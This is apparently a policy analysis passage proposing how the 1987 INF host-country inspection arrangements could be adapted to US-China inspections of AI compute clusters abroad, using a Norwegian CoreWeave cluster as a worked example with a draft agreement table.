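The best argument for the arrangement is that the hosts gave their consent in advance. If Norway could decide on each visit separately, a one-day delay might give a company time to stop a training run and delete the records. Consenting for a fixed term would also help the Norwegian government, because it would have to defend the decision in parliament only once rather than every time Chinese inspectors arrived.

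Baker's history supports starting an AI agreement small, perhaps with one or two clusters in willing countries. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

### Private owners and their customers

US commanders could order their own troops to open a bunker at Greenham Common. At Øvrebø, however, the staff work for private companies, CoreWeave owns the chips, and the data on them belongs to customers.

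The Chemical Weapons Convention treats private industry differently from a state's own facilities. It first defines the inspected state as the one on whose territory the inspection takes place. If an American company owns an ordinary chemical plant in Norway, Norway has to declare the plant and open it to inspectors. On that model, Norway would be responsible to China for Øvrebø, and the 1987 rule would be the wrong one to copy.

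There is still good reason to keep the United States responsible. China would be limiting its own AI development in return for American limits, so it would want an American promise about American companies. Norway also has little control over the records that CoreWeave or a customer such as OpenAI keeps in the United States. But the United States could not force a Norwegian landlord to let inspectors in, so Norwegian law would also have to impose duties on the companies.

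Britain passed such a law for the CFE Treaty. The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991* lets a minister authorize foreign inspectors to enter private premises once the government has granted a challenge inspection. Police may use reasonable force to help the inspectors. The occupier can demand to see the authorization, but no court may stop or delay the inspection. Anyone who obstructs it commits an offense, and so does a company director who consented to the obstruction.

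The maximum fine is level 3 on the British scale, currently £1,000, which is trivial for a cloud company. A country whose constitution guarantees access to the courts might also be unable to copy the ban on lawsuits. It could instead let the inspection go ahead and give the company a right to compensation afterwards.

Companies already accept similar duties under the chemical weapons ban. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, collects declarations from chemical companies under a 1996 act, and international inspectors check the declarations on site. A US Department of Commerce rule gave companies five working days to answer another state's questions about possible violations. That would be much too slow for an AI cluster, because the company could delete the relevant logs in that time.

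### What a visitor can see

A Soviet inspector could measure a missile canister at Comiso and know roughly what was inside, but looking at a server does not show what it is computing.

Closer inspection creates a second problem because, Daley argues, the data that could reveal a violation, such as network traffic and chip use, could also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power. If a government restricts access to protect these secrets, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access.

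*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes on-site audits and challenge inspections for computing, modeled on the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The chemical weapons system protects secrets through managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see and do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the state cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. In return, the state must allow as much access as it can and offer other evidence about anything it hides, and it cannot use secrecy to conceal a violation. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organization may require only the minimum information it needs.

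Some of the rules for inspecting chemical plants would transfer badly to AI clusters. Logging off a chemical plant's computers protects secrets without hindering the inspection much, but at an AI cluster the computers are what the inspectors came to examine. The timetable also allows too much delay. At an undeclared site, access can come as late as 108 hours after the team lands, compared with nine hours to reach an INF site. That delay matters less for chemicals, which can leave traces for weeks, than for a computation, which an operator can stop in seconds.

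The rule on random selection would transfer well. It lets inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or parts of a building, for themselves. Suppose that a cluster has 800 racks and the company has replaced the servers in 5% of them with dummies. If inspectors pick 60 racks at random, their chance of missing every dummy is about:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Inspectors might be shown dummy servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a US indictment that accuses three men of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. The paper recommends matching serial numbers to official records and checking the identity of company staff. Inspectors could also choose racks and ask the engineers to run a short test computation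 on each, which a dummy would fail.

Random checks can establish that the chips are there, but not what they were used for last month. The test for chemicals suggests one approach to that question, a device that tells inspectors only whether the chips' activity matches the company's declaration. Daley calls the general principle "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify that only the agreed information leaves the building. In Daley's view, whether this can work against a determined state is still conjecture.

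Another reply is to measure from a distance. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. It uses a training rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second as an illustration and models everyday use without one. But equipment between the chips and the meter can hide the training by suppressing that narrow band of frequencies, while leaving the rest of the signal intact.

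A sensor closer to the chips would be harder to fool in this way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training is hidden within declared everyday use. But installing such a sensor would need the host's consent.

Watching the cluster's internet connection would not help much either, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that, for now, physical access has to make up for immature technology.

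This is a serious objection to AI inspections in general, since it applies equally to a cluster in Texas, but it has little bearing on whether the 1987 arrangement is a good way to obtain a host country's consent.

### A cluster that stays and earns money

Inspections did not interrupt much at the missile bases, which were closing anyway. A cluster would be doing paid work during every visit. If one H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, shutting down all of Øvrebø for a day would cost:

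51,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.4 million.

Stopping 60 of the 800 racks would cost about $180,000 a day, assuming all the racks are equally powerful. CoreWeave could tolerate that a few times a year, though a customer might be less tolerant if the stoppage interrupted its training run.

Chemical weapons inspectors already visit working factories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they must not operate the plant themselves or delay its work unnecessarily. By Baker's rough estimate, the direct costs of inspecting AI development, including interruptions, would be no higher than those states accept for nuclear facilities. The estimate covers only large-scale development in data centers.

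A permanent facility also changes what a host agrees to. In 1987 Belgium could expect the missiles to leave within three years and the inspections to end within 13. Norway would be accepting Chinese inspections for as long as both the cluster and the treaty lasted. On this point, inspection of the chemical industry is a better guide than the missile bases.

### Hosts that want something in return

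The five western countries that hosted US missiles in 1987 were US allies, but a country that hosts an AI cluster may not be. It may also want more computing power, ideally its own.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes ambitions for digital sovereignty that range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Even close US allies have such ambitions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the Australian senator David Shoebridge, who complained that every layer of AI in Australia runs on foreign-controlled infrastructure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposals to control computing power also meet resistance from countries that fear protectionism and American dominance. An inspection system run by Washington and Beijing could easily add to that fear.

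Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states. It could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions if necessary. Their draft would also bar non-members from owning or operating, without supervision, AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. This might persuade a country that depends on imported chips to join. But a government that joins to avoid losing its chips has much less freedom than Belgium had, and might cooperate grudgingly.

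A gentler approach is to seek the host country's consent before a cluster is built. The missiles were already in Europe when the superpowers agreed on inspections, but many AI clusters do not exist yet. The United States could require the host to sign an inspection agreement before licensing the export of new chips. The host would then be deciding when it had most to gain, before the investment arrived. For a cluster that is already running, such as Oracle's in Indonesia, Washington would have to offer something else, perhaps a share of the computing time.

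### A draft agreement for one cluster in Norway

The draft below is for CoreWeave's cluster at Øvrebø. It assumes, as in Daley's example, a US-China treaty that requires both sides to declare large training runs and lets each inspect the other's clusters, including those in third countries. The 1987 terms come from the UK Treaty Series text and the Inspection Protocol.

| Subject | Term | Status | Reason |
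|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and Norway sign an agreement; Norway and China exchange notes that refer to it | Changed | The 1987 notes did not mention the hosts' agreement, so Moscow never accepted the hosts' powers under it |
| Responsibility | The United States answers to China for the cluster | From 1987 | China's bargain is with Washington, which has legal power over CoreWeave |
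| Notice | China tells Washington and Oslo at the same time, 16 hours before landing | Changed | The 1987 hosts depended on Washington for news; the Chemical Weapons Convention requires simultaneous notice |
| Freeze | From the moment of notice, CoreWeave keeps all logs and removes no chips | Changed | The 1987 freeze began after the team had named a site, and covered only missiles and equipment |
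| Point of entry | Kristiansand airport; the team reaches the site within three hours | Changed | The nine hours allowed in 1987 would only give a violator more time |
| Inspectors | Norway may reject any name on China's list without a reason, but not after notice of a visit | Changed | The 1987 grounds, a crime or an expulsion, would not keep out an engineer from a rival AI company |
| Escort | An American leads, a Norwegian official always takes part, and a CoreWeave engineer operates the machines | Changed | Norway gets its own account of the visit, and inspectors do not touch running systems |
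| Equipment | The United States and Norway check every device; anything that stores data stays in Norway | Changed | The joint check is from 1987, but a pocket-sized drive can hold a large AI model |
| Immunities | Inspectors are immune from arrest and most lawsuits, but officials may search their electronic devices | Changed | The 1987 protection for papers could now cover a stolen model |
| Trade secrets | Inspectors choose racks at random and see only whether the work matches the declaration; if CoreWeave hides anything, it must offer other evidence | New | The missile bases held no customers' work |
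| Personal data | Analysis takes place on site, and no personal data goes to China | New | European data protection law restricts such transfers |
| Company duties | Norwegian law requires whoever owns, houses, operates or uses the chips to cooperate, with fines based on revenue | New | Orders to US forces were enough at most of the 1987 sites |
| Cost | The United States pays Norway's costs and compensates CoreWeave for idle chips | Changed | In 1987 it paid for services it requested from the hosts, but the bases had no customers to lose |
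| Refusal | If inspectors cannot enter within 72 hours, the United States orders CoreWeave to shut down the cluster until they can | New | The 1987 texts had no clause on refusal |
| Sale | The site stays open to inspection for the full term, whoever owns the chips; the United States answers for it until Norway formally takes over | Changed | Former missile bases stayed open too, but nobody expected a base to change owners and keep working |
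| Amendment | Washington needs Norway's consent to any change in how inspectors work at Øvrebø, including new devices | Changed | The 1987 veto did not cover technical measures |
| Duration | Five years, renewable; Norway may leave with a year's notice | Changed | Thirteen years would outlast several generations of chips |

Norway's note to China could follow the British model closely. Norway would grant the inspection rights once China had promised to comply strictly with the treaty's inspection rules and the agreement between Norway and the United States. Norwegian law would otherwise still apply.

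China would probably object most to the rules on electronic devices. Its inspectors would want to take their measurements home, and would not want Norwegian or American officials reading their messages. As a compromise, China and the United States could each keep a sealed copy of the data in Norway. China could then be sure that nobody had altered the results.

American inspectors would want to see Chinese-owned clusters in third countries, and China would insist on the same protections there that American-owned clusters receive. Washington would therefore have to consider that any restriction on inspectors that shields OpenAI's work at Øvrebø would also make it easier for a Chinese company to hide something elsewhere.

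The right to leave on a year's notice gives an unhappy government a lawful way out and gives the other two governments time to move the chips. This right may look like a weakness, since China would want lasting access, but the lack of an exit clause in 1987 would not have stopped a determined host from refusing entry.

### If Norway refuses entry

Suppose Norway and China fall out two years into the agreement, and when a Chinese team announces a visit to Øvrebø, Norway refuses to let the team's aircraft land. The two countries have fallen out before. Beijing froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo.

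Norway has now broken its promises to both countries, and the United States has failed to provide the access it owed China. So far, this is the same result a Dutch refusal would have had in 1988.

Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. This would be unfair to the United States if Norway had refused on its own. But if the United States faced no consequences for a host's refusal, it could quietly ask a friendly government to refuse at a convenient moment.

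The Chemical Weapons Convention is milder when a state's facility is in a country outside the treaty. If the state cannot secure access, it must show that it took all necessary measures to do so. China would have trouble telling a sincere American effort from a staged one, so the draft requires the United States to order CoreWeave to shut the cluster down after 72 hours without access, whoever is to blame.

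The shutdown clause would work without Norway's cooperation, and China could check the result from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about one megawatt, which would put Øvrebø at roughly 51 megawatts. Heat images or electricity data would probably show whether a site of that size had shut down. It is much easier to tell that chips are off than what they are computing. China would still not know what the chips had computed before the shutdown, so the frozen logs would remain important.

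The clause has drawbacks. Congress would have to authorize such an order, and innocent customers would lose their service. Norway might also see it as blackmail. A less drastic solution would be to send inspectors from other countries. In challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, citizens of the requesting state cannot serve on the team, though that state can name an observer. The United States and China would need an international body to supply such a team, and the 1987 arrangement had no such body.

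### If CoreWeave sells the chips the day before

If CoreWeave sold every chip at Øvrebø to a Norwegian company the day before a Chinese inspection team landed in Kristiansand, the chips would no longer be US-owned. An arrangement limited to US-owned clusters might then not cover them, even though the machines had not moved and the same customer might still be using them.

An agreement that covered "US-owned clusters" might not let inspectors into CoreWeave's cluster in Norway after a new owner took over. The INF Treaty offers a better approach because it listed sites by name and kept bases open to inspection after the missiles had gone. The draft agreement does the same, so the inspectors can still enter the cluster. The new owner has the same duties under Norwegian law as CoreWeave had, and the United States remains responsible to China for the site until Norway agrees to take over that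 responsibility.

This would leave the United States responsible for a company it may not control. To protect itself, it could approve the original chip exports only on condition that any buyer accept the inspections. Without that condition, the United States might have to rely entirely on Norway to enforce the rules, and even the shutdown clause could fail.

Moving the chips is harder to deal with than selling them on paper. If trucks took the chips away before the notice arrived, the freeze would come too late. Inspectors would find empty racks, and they might learn from the logs what the chips had done but not where they had gone. The treaty would need a separate rule requiring the United States to report, within days, every transfer of chips from a listed site.

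The draft also does not cover chips that CoreWeave sold to a Norwegian company at another site before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union's SS-23 transfers exposed the same loophole in the INF Treaty. That treaty used data from 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing, so it missed missiles transferred in 1985. To close the loophole, an AI treaty could require both sides to declare all large transfers in the previous three years. China would then know where the chips had gone, though it would need Norway's agreement to inspect a Norwegian company's property.

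Inspecting the host's own clusters as well would be a more complete remedy, just as inspections under the CFE Treaty covered the hosts' own armed forces. Norway would then be giving up much more than Belgium did, and would have good reason to demand to become a party to the treaty.

### Facts that would strengthen or weaken the analogy

The confidential messages between Washington and the five hosts in 1987 would be valuable evidence of whether the arrangement could work outside an American alliance. If they show that the hosts bargained freely and that Washington met their demands, negotiators could expect similar terms to appeal to non-allies. If they show heavy American pressure, the arrangement probably depended on the alliance and would be a poor model for Indonesia.

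How much computing power an agreement would cover also depends on who owns the chips. If an American company turned out to own those at Johor Bahru, one agreement with Malaysia would cover more computing power than Øvrebø, Batam and Sines currently have together. An agreement based on American ownership will cover less over time if local companies own a growing share of the clusters abroad.

AI clusters could also be too numerous for this arrangement. The western host countries had twelve sites, few enough to list by name. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. If even a small fraction of these were in third countries and held AI chips, separate host agreements would become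 unmanageable unless the owners first moved the chips into a few large sites.

A successful trial of the sensors would strengthen the analogy most, because inspectors could then check a cluster almost as simply as they once counted missiles. American and Chinese engineers could test the sensors together on a working cluster, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to steal the model. Øvrebø would be a convenient place for the trial, but Batam would better test host consent, since Indonesia has no alliance with the United States.
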